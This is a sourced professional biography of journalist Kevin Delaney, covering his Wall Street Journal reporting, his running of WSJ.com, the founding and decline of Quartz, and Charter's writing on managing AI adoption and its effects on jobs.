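# Kevin Delaney: a professional biography

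## Reporter and web editor at The Wall Street Journal, 1999 to 2012

Kevin J. Delaney is an American journalist and editor who covered technology for The Wall Street Journal, ran the newspaper's website, WSJ.com, and then co-founded two publications, Quartz and Charter. On 27 October 2026 NBC News announced that he would join on 16 November as head of digital content and subscription, a new position, according to the memo in Talking Biz News' *NBC News hires Delaney as head of digital content and subscription*. Several online profiles are out of date and still have him running Charter. Among them are the World Economic Forum's *Kevin Delaney* and The Org's *Kevin Delaney*, which are otherwise the fullest sources for the dates of his jobs:

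- 1992: college intern, The Wall Street Journal
- 1994–96: producer, World Affairs Television, Montreal
- 1996–98: producer, Wall Street Journal Television, New York
- 1998: staff reporter, SmartMoney magazine, New York
- 1999–2008: reporter, The Wall Street Journal, Paris and then San Francisco
- July 2008–December 2009: deputy managing editor, WSJ.com
- December 2009–early 2012: managing editor, WSJ.com
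- 2012–October 2019: co-founder, editor in chief and co-chief executive, Quartz
- December 2019–September 2020: senior editor, The New York Times
- 2020–21: senior editor, The Information, and head of content, Stck.me
- From 2020: co-founder, chief executive and editor in chief, Charter
- Until 2026: editor in chief, The San Francisco Standard, which had bought Charter
- From November 2026: head of digital content and subscription, NBC News

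### Early jobs

Delaney graduated from Yale with a history degree in 1994. He had interned at the Journal midway through his studies, which is probably why some accounts say he joined the paper in 1992. After university he went into television. In Wotapka's *Media Movers* (2023), an interview with a former Journal colleague, he recalled creating a national business programme in Canada and then helping to launch a television station for the Journal. He next worked briefly at SmartMoney, which he described as the Journal's magazine startup. Much of what follows about his years as an editor comes from the same interview, which he gave more than a decade after the events.

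Delaney became a Journal reporter in 1999, first in Paris, where he wrote about technology among other subjects, and later in San Francisco, where he covered Google, Yahoo and other internet companies. In San Francisco he sat near Pui-Wing Tam, who covered Hewlett-Packard; Rob Guth, who covered Microsoft; and Nick Wingfield. The four often shared bylines. He remembered their job as writing what nobody else had written, whether "scoops of fact or of insight".

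### Three stories about Google

In April 2004 investors were waiting for Google to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 27 April the Journal published "At Google, Mum's the Word about Almost Everything", by Robin Sidel, Mylene Mangalindan and Delaney. *The Google IPO* (Hild, 2008), a law journal article on the share sale, draws on their story to report that Google had banned investment bankers from its headquarters in 2003 and was preparing any offering in secret. Two days after the story appeared, Google filed its registration statement with the US securities regulator.

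Google then sold its shares by auction, instead of following the usual method, in which investment banks sound out their clients and set a price. Bidders stated how many shares they wanted and the most they would pay, and all the successful ones paid the same price. Google had suggested a range of $108 to $135 a share for 25.7 million shares, but on 18 August it sold 19.6 million at $85. The shares closed their first day of trading 18% higher, at $100.34. Supporters of auctions expect little first-day jump, because an auction should set a price close to the true market price. Hild notes the irony that Google's gain was close to the average for American offerings between 1980 and 2001, which was 18.8%.

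Delaney's front-page story of 8 May 2007, *You're a Nobody Unless Your Name Googles Well*, which he wrote alone, was about people who were hard to find through search engines. Abigail Garvey had been easy to find online until she married in 2000 and became Abigail Wilson. Her epidemiology papers then appeared below wedding announcements and genealogy records for other Abigail Wilsons, and job interviewers questioned the publications on her résumé because they could not find them. A Los Angeles singer who had renamed himself "AM" was competing with an estimated 2.3 billion results, including some for AM radio stations. An IBM researcher called Jason Smith had started signing his name "Jason McC Smith", which put his page at the top of the results, but only for people who knew to type the extra letters.

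There was already a small market for remedies. For $4.95 a month, a company called Ziggs would buy advertisements beside search results that linked to a customer's profile. Delaney also gathered figures to show that the problem could put people at a disadvantage. The search engine Ask.com estimated that 7% of all searches were for a person's name, and in a survey by ExecuNet, an executive networking firm, more than 80% of executive recruiters said they routinely looked candidates up.

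Delaney also wrote that expectant parents "routinely" ran possible names through search engines. James Joyner, a professor of security studies, replied in *Google Friendly Names* that some surely did, but that he would be surprised if the practice were routine. His doubt was reasonable, since Delaney gave no figure for parents and described only one case in detail, that of the Wilsons, who considered the rare name Kohler and settled on Benjamin. Freakonomics' *A Google-Wrinkle in the Name Game* questioned whether a searchable name would help a child much. It made a comparison to women with distinctively Black names, who had ended up as well off as women with more traditional ones. The recruiters' survey doesn't settle this, because it shows that employers search for candidates, not that a rare name gets anyone hired.

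The third story, *Google Plans Service to Store Users' Data* (Delaney and Vara, 2007), was a straightforward scoop published on 27 November 2007. Citing people familiar with the plan, Delaney and fellow Journal reporter Vauhini Vara wrote that Google was building a service to store essentially everything people kept on their computers' hard drives. Users would be able to reach their files from any computer or phone with a password and share them with friends. Some storage would be free, and Google would charge for the rest. Google wanted the service to work like another hard drive on the desktop, so that users wouldn't have to click through web pages to upload a file, and it hoped to let them search all their files from a single box. Staff had at one point called the project "My Stuff".

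Delaney and Vara described the plan as part of a wider move from personal computer software to web software, which threatened Microsoft's Windows and Office businesses. Chris Capossela, a Microsoft vice president, told them that some consumers did not trust online storage. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that files on a company's servers could have weaker legal protection than files at home. Delaney and Vara also wrote that copyright holders might object to the sharing of music.

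Reuters' *Google Plans Service to Store Users' Data* (2007) relayed the report the same day. Rumours of such a service had been going round for more than a year, as TechNewsWorld's *Google Eyes Online Storage* pointed out, and Delaney and Vara themselves cited a document that Google had accidentally released in March 2006, which referred to a "GDrive". They added a description of the product, which held up well, and a possible launch date. One of their sources thought the service might appear within a few months, but Google Drive did not launch until April 2012. They had warned that Google might still change course or shelve the plan.

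### The memo of July 2007

Covering these companies gave Delaney a low opinion of how newspapers, including his own, were using the web. Quartz's biography of him, *Kevin J. Delaney*, says he became convinced during this period that newspapers could do more to help good journalism thrive online. In the summer of 2007, Alan Murray, who had just taken charge of WSJ.com, asked Delaney what he would do if he were running it. Delaney wrote his answer over the Fourth of July weekend, and by his own account it came to more than 20 pages.

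The argument was about distribution, the routes by which journalism reaches readers. Newspapers had controlled their own route, from the printing press to the doorstep. On the web, Delaney observed, Google and Yahoo were gathering enormous audiences with no journalism of their own, or with inferior material, while news organisations that had the journalism were missing chances to reach those people. (When he retold this in 2023, he also named Twitter and Facebook, but said that they came to matter later.) On this view, better articles alone would not close the gap, and the Journal also had to learn how readers found things.

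Three of his recommendations followed from that:

- Search engine optimisation is the practice of writing and structuring web pages so that search engines rank them higher. A headline in the words that people actually type into Google is a simple example.
- An evergreen article is one that stays useful long after publication, such as a guide to choosing a pension. A search engine can go on sending readers to it for years, whereas breaking news draws most of its audience within hours. Delaney wanted a separate strategy for each.
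- Data journalism means reporting that starts from the collection and analysis of data, where a conventional story starts from interviews and documents.

Delaney said in 2023 that these ideas "seem obvious now" but that the Journal was doing little about any of them at the time. Others at the paper had noticed the underlying problem. In a front-page column in December 2007, Paul Steiger, a former managing editor of the Journal, recalled being stunned to learn that the paper's readers mainly checked share prices on Yahoo. Roush (2007), in *Paul Steiger has left the building*, quotes the passage.

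Delaney's account of search needs some qualification, because the Journal had started working on it before he became an editor there. WSJ.com charged for access, and *Morning Keynote*, Search Engine Roundtable's notes on a conference talk, put its paying subscribers at 900,000, at $99 a year, with 77% renewing. At full price that is about $89 million a year, a strong reason not to give articles away to readers arriving from Google. Corbin (2008) reported in *WSJ* that Gordon McLeod, president of the Journal's digital network, said in March 2008, in what seems to have been the same talk, that the company had at first debated whether to let Google's software read its pages at all. By then the Journal had made more of its material free, and readers who came from Google could open an article before being asked to subscribe. McLeod showed a graph of rising search traffic. The memo therefore seems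 to have expanded on the Journal's existing interest in search rather than started it, though it also went well beyond search.

### Running WSJ.com

The memo helped bring Delaney back to New York, where he became deputy managing editor of WSJ.com in July 2008. That date comes from a later memo, published by Talking Biz News, in which Robert Thomson, then managing editor of the whole newspaper, promoted him to managing editor of the website. Thomson called him "deftly digital" and credited him with commissioning articles, arranging outside partnerships and building topics pages. A topics page collects a newspaper's coverage of one subject at a permanent address. It is similar to an evergreen article, so Thomson's remark is contemporary evidence that Delaney was following at least some of his own advice.

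Delaney probably got the top job in December 2009, though biographies disagree about the date. He replaced Rebecca Blumenstein, whose new post as a deputy managing editor of the paper began that month, according to Poynter's *Romenesko+ Memos* (2011). Adweek's *WSJ.com Gets New Digital Czar* covered the two promotions a day apart. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote when Delaney left that he had got the job in "late 2009". The Org gives the date as 2010, perhaps because he only settled into the job in the new year.

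Most of the account of what he did in the job comes from his own recollection. He told Wotapka that he quickly hired the Journal's first staff specialist in search engine optimisation and set up strategies for evergreen articles. He also approved ambitious data journalism, including "What They Know", Julia Angwin's series on online privacy. He said that WSJ.com also supported two kinds of work that the newsroom undervalued, computer-assisted reporting and coverage of management and the workplace. Although neither was strictly the website's responsibility, he funded both because he thought Journal readers wanted them and they had little other support in the company.

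Delaney recalled having to fight, "often unsuccessfully", to persuade editors to write more interesting headlines and to put stories online when news broke. Many preferred to hold them for the next morning's paper. This made sense in print, where it kept rivals from seeing an exclusive early, but it meant that readers searching the web for the news that afternoon found another publication's story.

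He responded with a training programme called DJ@DJ, short for "digital journalism at Dow Jones", the Journal's parent company. He ran it with two colleagues from human resources, Meredith Lubitz and Lorna Hagen. Reporters and editors came in for a week of training, met company executives and went on outings together. Delaney thought the newsroom would have come round to the web anyway, but that the programme seemed to speed this up "at least on the margins". A year into his time in charge, the Journal was still adapting its print desks to live publication. In December 2010 Thomson, the paper's editor, appointed four "Real-Time Deputies" to the national, world, corporate and investing desks and told them to improve coverage for WSJ.com and the Dow Jones newswires, according to Talking Biz News' *WSJ, Dow Jones name news desk deputies* (2010).

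It is harder to say how many more people read the site as a result. In 2023 Delaney spoke of the chance to reach tens of millions more readers a month through search and other routes, but that was a potential gain. His biography on the Quartz site credits him with efforts that "helped greatly expand the Journal's online readership", but it gives no numbers, and Quartz was his own company. There is a subscriber count from early 2008 but no later figure to compare it with. Growth in those years is entirely plausible because search traffic was rising before he took over, but that also makes it difficult to say how much of the growth was due to him.

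Colleagues seem to have rated him highly. When he resigned in January 2012, Swisher called it "a blow to the Journal's online efforts", in a post that Roush quoted. She was not neutral, since her site, All Things D, also belonged to Dow Jones, and she said openly that he was a favourite there. The Journal replaced him with Raju Narisetti, whose wider brief covered WSJ.com, MarketWatch, SmartMoney.com and three foreign-language editions. Atlantic Media hired Delaney to edit what MediaPost's *Narisetti To Edit WSJ Digital Net, Atlantic Media Grabs Delaney* (2012) described as a "digital-first" global business publication and a presumed competitor to the Journal. It launched later that year as Quartz.

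## Co-founder and editor of Quartz, 2012 to 2019

Atlantic Media, which published The Atlantic magazine, wanted to start a free, online-only business publication. At the end of 2011, its owner, David Bradley, and its president, Justin Smith, approached Delaney about editing it, according to the media and advertising trade publication Digiday. Bradley also called Alan Murray, whose question about WSJ.com had prompted the 2007 memo. Murray told Talking Biz News that he replied, "Dammit, you've found the right guy."

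Quartz launched on 24 September 2012 with a staff of 25, about 20 of them journalists. It could also use Atlantic Media's advertising, analytics and finance departments, as Roush noted in *The economics of the Quartz biz news site* (2012). Delaney ran the journalism as editor in chief. His co-founder Jay Lauf, who came from The Atlantic and would later join him at Charter, ran the business side as publisher. The third co-founder, Zach Seward, had run social media at the Journal. He started as a senior editor and led a team of journalists who could also program. In May 2016 Delaney gave him full responsibility for product and technology, in a memo that Roush published in *Quartz promotes Seward to SVP, Antunes to EE, Landy to ME* (2016).

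Delaney told Wotapka that Bradley's instruction was to be "bold and creative" in every regard. In FIPP's *Quartz editor-in-chief on engaging advertising, videos and charts*, Delaney said the founders began by asking what The Economist would look like if someone created it now.

### The design and the reasons for it

Like the memo, most of Quartz's design was based on a view about how readers would find articles. In 2007 Delaney had wanted the Journal to reach more people through search engines. By 2012 he expected Quartz's readers to come mainly through links shared on social media, and often to open them on a phone.

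He therefore had the site designed for tablets and phones first, then for desktop computers. In an interview with Roush (2012), *The reasoning behind biz news site Quartz*, he said that starting with a tablet leads to a different structure because it puts a premium on getting information to people efficiently. The website behaved like an app, but readers could open and share any article without downloading anything. Joshua Benton, reviewing the site on launch day in Nieman Lab's *Quartz* (2012), found that it apparently did not work in Internet Explorer and was sluggish even on a new iPad. Benton wanted Quartz to succeed, and disclosed that he had worked with Delaney on a college newspaper and had once hired Seward.

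Quartz also launched without a homepage. Anyone who typed in qz.com went straight to the full text of the top story, with the next story below it. Delaney told Digiday in late 2012 that 90% of visitors arrived by clicking a link to a particular article, so each article had to be compelling by itself. He told FIPP that time spent on a homepage would have been "a distraction". By about 2015 Quartz had a homepage, a short news briefing that he described as experimental.

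Quartz replaced beats, the fixed subjects that newspapers assign to reporters, with Obsessions. Digiday's *Caught in the mushy middle* (2020) describes a Quartz style guide in which the economy of Africa is a beat and Chinese investment in Africa is an Obsession. Before the launch, Delaney used the Chinese consumer as his example. He argued that understanding Chinese consumers would help readers understand the country's economic transition, the stability of its government and its value as a market. He also said that Quartz would not cover every small move in the market or every company's quarterly earnings, which would have been difficult with about 20 journalists.

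Benton thought the idea was less radical than it sounded. Quartz's first list of Obsessions included "China's slowdown" and low interest rates, where another newsroom might have had the Chinese economy and central banks. He called this a slight evolution, though he liked that Quartz could drop an Obsession when it stopped mattering. Digiday later reported that the system allowed reporters to become more scattered.

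Delaney chose native advertising for revenue, paid material designed to look and read like the publication around it. He said banner advertisements had "a finite lifetime" as a way to support a business, and that both banners and paywalls got between readers and articles. Boeing, Cadillac, Chevron and Credit Suisse signed up as launch sponsors. Their material ran among the news stories under the name Quartz Bulletin, and Smith promised that Quartz would label it clearly, according to Roush.

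Delaney overstated in 2023 when he said that Quartz had run "only native advertising". Benton saw plenty of display advertisements on the first day, and Quartz's own studio later made custom banners as well as sponsored articles. It is more accurate to say that Quartz refused the industry's standard formats, including pop-ups and the commercials that play before a video. For about two years advertisers accepted this and paid a high price, around $75 per thousand times an advertisement appeared.

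Articles followed what Delaney called the Quartz curve. He wanted them to be either under 500 words, which people would share, or over 1,000, which could offer narrative and analysis. The style guide put the upper threshold at 800. At a conference covered in *Why Quartz does not publish 500 to 800 word articles*, he explained that anything in between was too long to be shared and too short for narrative and analysis. He complained that newsrooms put too much effort into stories of about that length that their rivals also had. His evidence that long articles could work included a 7,800-word piece by Steve LeVine about battery technology, which he said had been extremely popular.

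### A Quartz story and a conventional one

Delaney complained that conventional news stories buried their best material. They opened with what he called a "throat-clearing" paragraph, followed by a bland one explaining why the story mattered, and reporters then filled them out with background. He asked why the most interesting fact, chart or anecdote shouldn't be the focus of the article and its headline.

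When Steve Ballmer announced in August 2013 that he would step down as chief executive of Microsoft, the company's shares jumped. Quartz combined that rise with the size of his shareholding in its headline: "Steve Ballmer just made $625 million by firing himself." The figure is surprising enough to share, and readers can infer from it what investors thought of his leadership. Gideon Lichfield, then an editor at Quartz, told Digiday that this was an archetypal response to breaking news there. A conventional report would open with the announcement, then cover his record and possible successors. It might mention the share price lower down, and his shareholding lower still, if at all. The Quartz format has a drawback, since readers who want to know what will happen to Microsoft next may have to look elsewhere.

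Charts could serve the same purpose as a striking number. One early article, about Walmart's mixed messages before the holiday shopping season, used a graph of the company's quarterly overheads. Seward's team built a tool called Chartbuilder so that reporters could make simple charts themselves. At traditional newspapers at the time, getting a graphic into a story could take several people. Delaney's whole newsroom was now doing a basic form of the data journalism that the Journal memo had recommended.

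Quartz also departed from convention with its morning email, the Daily Brief, which it wrote to be useful by itself. Many publications' newsletters were lists of headlines meant to send people back to the website. The Daily Brief had separate editions for Asia, Europe and North America. In a 2016 interview quoted in One Man and His Blog's *Quartz finally burns out* (2025), Lauf remembered asking, "How could an email we receive every morning make us smarter?" The email grew from 7,000 subscribers to nearly 50,000 during 2013, and had reached 160,000 by the time Delaney spoke to FIPP.

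Quartz also began experimenting with chatbots while Delaney was in charge. Its news app presented stories as a chat conversation full of animated images, six years before ChatGPT, as The Rebooting pointed out, though the two were alike only in their interface. By July 2018 the company had a bot studio, according to MediaPost's *Uzabase Buys 'Quartz,' Expands 'NewsPicks'*. It also had a grant-funded AI Studio, which helped reporters use machine learning in investigations. Ten days after Quartz announced Delaney's departure, Nieman Lab's *Publishers are going to live or die* (2019) described the AI Studio as already running, so it almost certainly started under him too. Seward was responsible for product and technology by then and probably deserves much of the credit.

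### Growth, losses and the sale to Uzabase

Quartz had 4 million monthly readers by December 2013, about 15 million by late 2015 and 22 million in August 2017. Its staff had grown to 215, including 100 journalists, by July 2018, according to FIPP's *Japanese media company Uzabase to acquire Quartz from Atlantic Media*.

Talking Biz News named Delaney its business journalist of the year for 2013, saying he had shown that free, high-quality business journalism could find an audience online. It called the choice "purely subjective". Quartz later won two general-excellence awards from the Online News Association and a world's best website award from the Society for News Design, according to the Reuters Institute's *Zach Seward*. In June 2018, Quartz won a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism.

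The finances were much weaker. In 2013 Quartz planned to become profitable in 2015, but it first announced an operating profit for 2016, when revenue rose 60%, according to Nieman Reports. It never had another profitable year. In 2017 revenue fell by about 10%, to roughly $27 million, and the company lost $8 million, CJR reported. In a 2025 essay quoted in *What was Quartz?*, Seward wrote that Quartz "never made money" and had lost more than $40 million between 2012 and 2018. His claim that it never made money conflicts with the reported 2016 profit, but the total loss suggests how exceptional that year was.

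On 2 July 2018 Atlantic Media agreed to sell Quartz to Uzabase, the Japanese owner of the subscription news service NewsPicks. The price was to be between $75 million and $110 million, depending on Quartz's results for the rest of the year. Nieman Lab later put it at $86 million, while some reports give the minimum of $75 million. People with knowledge of the company told Digiday they estimated that Bradley had roughly broken even. Under the deal, Delaney and Lauf went from co-presidents to co-chief executives, according to Quartz (2018). MediaPost's *Quartz Taps Cofounder Seward As CEO* says they had been co-chief executives since 2012, which seems to be a mistake.

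Revenue recovered to $34.8 million in 2018. In 2019 it fell to $26.9 million, and Quartz lost $18.4 million.

### The paywall and Delaney's departure

Delaney had opposed paywalls from the beginning. In 2012 he said they created too much friction for a publication trying to build a large readership, and in 2017 he promised in Digiday's *Quartz's Kevin Delaney* that "The core of Quartz will always remain free." But late in 2018 Quartz introduced a paid membership at $14.99 a month or about $100 a year, and in May 2019 it added a metered paywall, which let people read a few articles before they had to pay.

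Poynter (2022) reported that Uzabase favoured subscriptions and pressed Quartz to adopt them. Uzabase's pressure probably explains only part of Quartz's move to subscriptions, because Lauf said at the time of the sale that Quartz had sped up its own subscription plans earlier that year, before a deal looked likely.

Quartz was already losing readers, with monthly visitors falling by 11% between 2018 and 2019. In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to show more posts from users and fewer from publishers. Kira Bindrim, Quartz's executive editor, said the shift in traffic had "left us not entirely sure what the levers were". The paywall probably made matters worse. Poynter reported that revenue fell sharply after the paywall went up, as the audience shrank. But advertising was getting harder to sell anyway, because most publishers now had studios making native advertisements, so the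 two effects are difficult to separate.

Membership was too small to make up the difference. Quartz attracted more than 10,000 members in the first year, according to MediaPost's *Katherine Bell Named EIC Of 'Quartz,' Strong Focus On Membership*. At the full annual price, 10,000 members would bring in about $1 million. In the first half of 2019, Quartz lost more than $16 million on revenue of less than $12 million. Uzabase said it expected the advertising business to make a profit over the full year and attributed the large overall loss to its investment in membership.

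On 7 October 2019 Quartz announced that Delaney was leaving to pursue other projects, as Zacharias reported in *Delaney leaves post as co-CEO and editor in chief at Quartz* (2019). Delaney said that Quartz had "an excellent home in Uzabase" and that the handover strengthened his confidence in its future. Yusuke Umeda, Uzabase's chief executive, called him "one of the most creative and forward-thinking journalists of his generation" in a message to staff published by Talking Biz News. Seward, who replaced the two co-chief executives, told Nieman Lab that by early September, when planning for 2020 began, they had decided to leave. Lauf stayed as chairman and Delaney as an adviser. Digiday later described Delaney's exit as the culmination of a series of departures by senior editors that had hurt morale.

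### Quartz after Delaney

Uzabase cut 80 jobs in May 2020 and that November sold Quartz to Seward and the staff at a loss of $55 million, according to Ponsford (2020), in *Uzabase records $55m loss as it sells Quartz to CEO Zachary Seward*. Quartz dropped its paywall in April 2022, and later that month G/O Media, a digital publisher owned by a private equity firm, bought it for less than $10 million. G/O sold it in April 2025 to Redbrick, a Canadian software company, which kept only two people from the newsroom. Waugh found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (2026) that by October 2026 a single writer, apparently making heavy use of AI, was producing nearly all the website's stories, including at least 52 on one day. Most of the stories were rewrites of other publications' reporting, although Quartz's newsletters and a new podcast still seemed to offer original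 journalism.

Quartz's original design was partly to blame for this decline. It relied on social networks for free traffic and on companies paying high prices for advertisements that Quartz had to make one at a time, and neither lasted. Delaney had argued for search at the Journal, but according to Digiday, Quartz missed much of the era when publishers depended on Google traffic, and it turned to search seriously only when Facebook became unreliable. The losses also began well before Uzabase bought Quartz.

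Some of the trouble came from Quartz departing from its original design. By 2017 it was expanding into lifestyle coverage and chasing stories about Trump and Brexit, and staff complained that its articles were starting to look like everyone else's. A former employee told Digiday that Quartz had lost sight of its purpose as an Economist for the present day. Delaney was still editor, so this counts against how he ran Quartz, though not against his original idea.

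Other explanations concern events after he left. Advertising sales in the first quarter of 2020 were 54% lower than a year earlier. In Tobitt's *G/O Media CEO says future for Quartz 'extremely bright'*, the media consultant David Kaplan blamed G/O for withdrawing support from serious journalism. Jim Spanfeller, G/O's chief executive, replied that Quartz had been in a dire state when he bought it, partly because reporters chose their own stories, and that page views rose by about 300% in ten months once editors took more control. But Similarweb estimated that visits fell by 32% over the year to March 2025. The rise in page views may only mean that each visitor was clicking through more pages, and Quartz was publishing slideshows at the time.

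The email newsletter was probably the most durable part of the design. Quartz had more than a million newsletter subscribers when Redbrick bought it, and Redbrick said it planned to connect Quartz to its newsletter advertising business.

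## Charter and his views on AI and work, 2020 to 2026

After Quartz, Delaney worked briefly for other publications. On 23 December 2019 James Bennet, then editorial page editor of The New York Times, announced that Delaney would join the Opinion department for six months to help lead its "next big project". Bennet didn't describe the project in the memo, which Roush published in *Quartz founding editor Delaney to join NY Times* (2019). According to the dates in his online profiles, Delaney stayed until September 2020, somewhat longer than planned. He then became a senior editor at The Information, a subscription site covering technology, and head of content at Stck.me. The Stck.me job is the least documented of these jobs, and his biographies for the Aspen Ideas Festival and MIT Technology Review's events mention only the Times and The Information.

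### From a book idea to a company

Delaney told Wotapka that while running teams at the Journal and Quartz he had looked for good advice on managing people, and that everything he found fell short. In 2020, when the pandemic had sent office workers home, he considered writing a book on the subject. He decided that the research and practices were changing too fast for a book, and that it made more sense to start an organisation to cover them continuously.

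Delaney dates the decision to start Charter to 2020, while TheWrap's *San Francisco Standard Buys Charter* gives 2021 as the founding year. The earliest article on TIME's page of his work, about bosses and the future of work, is from July 2021. He most likely began the project in 2020 and it became a business the next year, which would fit with his working at The Information until 2021.

He named Erin Grau, Alex MacCallum and Jay Lauf, his co-founder at Quartz, as partners in the venture. Grau, who became chief operating officer, had been head of people and culture at the luggage company Away and head of transformation at The New York Times, according to the publishing platform Ghost. Roush (2025), in *SF Standard buying Charter; Delaney to be EIC*, lists only Grau and Lauf as Delaney's co-founders.

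The founders started without outside investors. Lauf discussed the early business with Morrissey in a podcast episode, *The future of work*. Charter wanted most of its income to come from direct payments, but at that point most still came from advertising. Quartz had turned to paying readers only after six years, whereas Charter planned for it early on. By December 2023, Charter had a main newsletter, a second one on workplace technology, a paid membership called Charter Pro, and events. Its website also offered team memberships, training and advisory services. There seem to be no public revenue figures showing whether memberships ever overtook advertising.

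Charter eventually raised $4 million. Its backers included Bloomberg Beta, an investment fund; Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information; and David Bradley, who had financed Quartz. Delaney had worked for two of them. Roush reported in *SF Standard is closing Charter* (2026) that FT Ventures, an arm of the Financial Times, also invested.

A partnership with TIME gave Charter a way to reach people who had never heard of it. Charter's articles appeared on TIME's website with a notice that Charter had created them independently of TIME's editorial staff. TIME's page for Delaney lists 145 of these partner articles and six that he wrote for the magazine itself.

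Delaney wanted readers to trust Charter as they trusted Harvard Business Review, and executives to get from it the kind of research they bought from Gartner and consulting firms. He also believed that better workplaces would improve society, because people meet a wider range of others at work than elsewhere and can learn there how to handle disagreement. Charter's customers, though, were mainly executives and "people leaders", the managers in charge of human resources. This matters when reading his articles on AI, because one of his main arguments was that these managers should have more influence.

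### What he wanted managers to do about AI

Delaney's article "How Generative AI Will Change All Knowledge Work" came out on 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. TIME's summary of the article mentions how quickly and broadly work would change.

Delaney made his fullest argument on 16 June 2023, in Charter's *The AI Mandate for People Leaders*. He wrote that AI tools are only useful to a company if its staff adopt them and find tasks for them, so introducing AI is largely a matter of managing people. He thought human resources managers were better suited to this than other executives, because they know what each role involves, where the skills are and what training is available. They can also encourage workers to experiment with AI within limits set for security and privacy. In his view, finance chiefs tend to focus on efficiency and therefore on short-term savings,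 while technical chiefs are generally less equipped to think about the value of an organisation's people.

If a company were considering a chatbot for customer service, a finance chief would, in Delaney's view, probably start with how many salaries it could save, while a people leader would be more likely to ask which parts of the job it should take over and what the staff could do with the time. In a companion article published the same day, Delaney discussed this choice between automation, where AI replaces a person at a task, and augmentation, where it helps the person do it. He wanted companies to use AI to create better jobs as well as to cut costs.

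He acknowledged that Charter knew of few organisations where human resources was leading the planning, and asked readers to send in examples. Ten days later, Burton and Confino (2023), in the Fortune article *How HR became central to the A.I. workplace experiment*, described human resources departments as the testing ground for generative AI at work. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a department can try out AI on its own tasks, such as answering questions about benefits, without having any say over how the rest of the company uses it. But Delaney had few examples, so his case rested mostly on reasoning about what different executives are good at. There was little evidence yet that companies did better when human resources took the lead.

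In the summer of 2023 Charter turned the argument into a briefing for human resources managers, with four tasks: raise the organisation's "AI aptitude", lay the groundwork for experiments, get staff to drive innovation, and plan for the future. Charter (2023) cited a survey by the consulting firm BCG to support its call for urgency. In the survey, nearly half of managers but only 20% of frontline employees said they used generative AI at least weekly. The gap suggests one problem with leaving adoption to managers, who may understand how AI fits their own work better than how it fits everyone else's.

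### Giving workers a say

Charter's main research on AI and workers was a 2023 study called *Using AI in Ways that Enhance Worker Dignity and Inclusion*. Charter based it partly on a survey of workers and managers. According to SHRM's *Using AI in Ways that Enhance Worker Dignity and Inclusion*, a short summary from the American association for human resources professionals, men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and different age groups varied strikingly in how they used AI tools and in how they felt about the effect on jobs. Charter recommended that employers:

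- involve workers in deciding how the organisation uses AI tools
- tell them clearly how the tools might affect their work
- ask them how they want to be trained.

SHRM's summary doesn't give a sample size or percentages, or specify which groups used AI more or worried more, so it is hard to judge how much the differences matter. A survey of what workers want also can't by itself show that companies do better when they provide it. Charter's playbook also cites research by the Pew Research Center on which American workers were most exposed to AI, and its references link to people at the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and at Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

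Delaney returned to these recommendations a year later in TIME's *As Employers Embrace AI, Workers Fret—and Seek Input* (21 June 2024). He reported that workers were asking in surveys for much the same things: communication, training and involvement. His best example was Accenture, a professional services company that had built its own version of ChatGPT to help employees write sales proposals. It involved its proposal writers in designing and testing the tool and gave extensive training to the roughly 1,500 people who used it. A senior proposal writer there told him that cutting out low-value work left more time for strategy. This is encouraging, but it is one employee's view, and Delaney gave no figures for the results.

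He contrasted two attempts to use AI more aggressively. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and forecast that it would add $40 million to the year's profit. Etsy, the online marketplace, sent its customers to a chatbot by default and "they hated it", according to its chief executive, Josh Silverman. Delaney judged that, as of mid-2024, AI tools in American businesses covered some of a worker's tasks and saved time but had little effect on the business overall. By October 2025 he was interviewing the chief executive of Replit, a coding company, for an article headed "What It Means to Have AI Coworkers".

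Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) covered a study of American jobs by Gallup and three other organisations. In the study, 55% of respondents wanted more say over new technology such as AI, and the share was similar at every level of education. The link with job satisfaction in the headline is harder to interpret, because employers that consult their staff may also pay or treat them better.

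Workers' bargaining power also changed while Delaney was covering the subject. In July 2021 he wrote "As Workers Gain Power, Bosses Will Shape the Future of Work", on the premise that leaders had to rethink their organisations to attract and keep staff. In September 2025, according to TIME's list of his articles, he was advising on what to do as the labour market shifted power to employers. This shift probably weakened one practical reason for companies to take his advice, the fear that unhappy workers would leave. The other reason, that AI tools work better when the people using them have helped to choose them, didn't depend on the job market.

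### Jobs

In his own comments on AI and the economy, Delaney focused more on who would gain than on how many jobs would be lost. While he was Charter's chief executive, he told GZERO Media in a Davos interview, *This year's Davos is different because of the AI agenda*, that it was "easy to believe that actually the gains will not be distributed broadly". He compared AI with globalisation and saw a risk that people who missed out on the progress would turn to populist politics.

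He also worried about how young people would start their careers. In the 2024 TIME article he asked how they would learn a business's judgement, values and culture if AI did the entry-level tasks, but he offered no solution. In March 2023 he had argued that the technology industry had layoffs "all wrong", because research showed that they often hurt a company's financial performance over time. That research may not apply to companies where AI can do the work of the people who leave.

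His best-known article on the subject is probably his report from the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, dated 25 January 2026, because it contains a startling number. Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the telecoms company Verizon, told the audience that unemployment of 20% to 30% was possible within two to five years. Delaney reported this scenario without endorsing it, and Charter's article included a range of other views:

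- Schulman expected most customer service and programming work to disappear and legal work perhaps to halve. "To what will you reskill?" he asked. Verizon had set up a $20 million fund to retrain laid-off employees and help them find jobs, and he suggested new forms of taxation to spread wealth.
- Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, expected AI to displace about 10% of jobs at his company but thought IBM would add more than it lost. He wanted employers to be open with workers about this.
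- Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, favoured phasing in automation. He would welcome government bans on replacing people with AI en masse, if they became necessary.
- Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought that people who used AI could improve faster than AI itself. He suggested apprenticeships in which employers would not expect beginners to outperform AI at first.

Schulman later made it clearer that his scenario was a warning. In Axios' *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman's hard truths* (April 2026), he made it conditional on business and government failing to act faster. Verizon's own record does little to support the scenario so far. The company announced 13,000 job cuts in November 2025 but said AI was not the reason.

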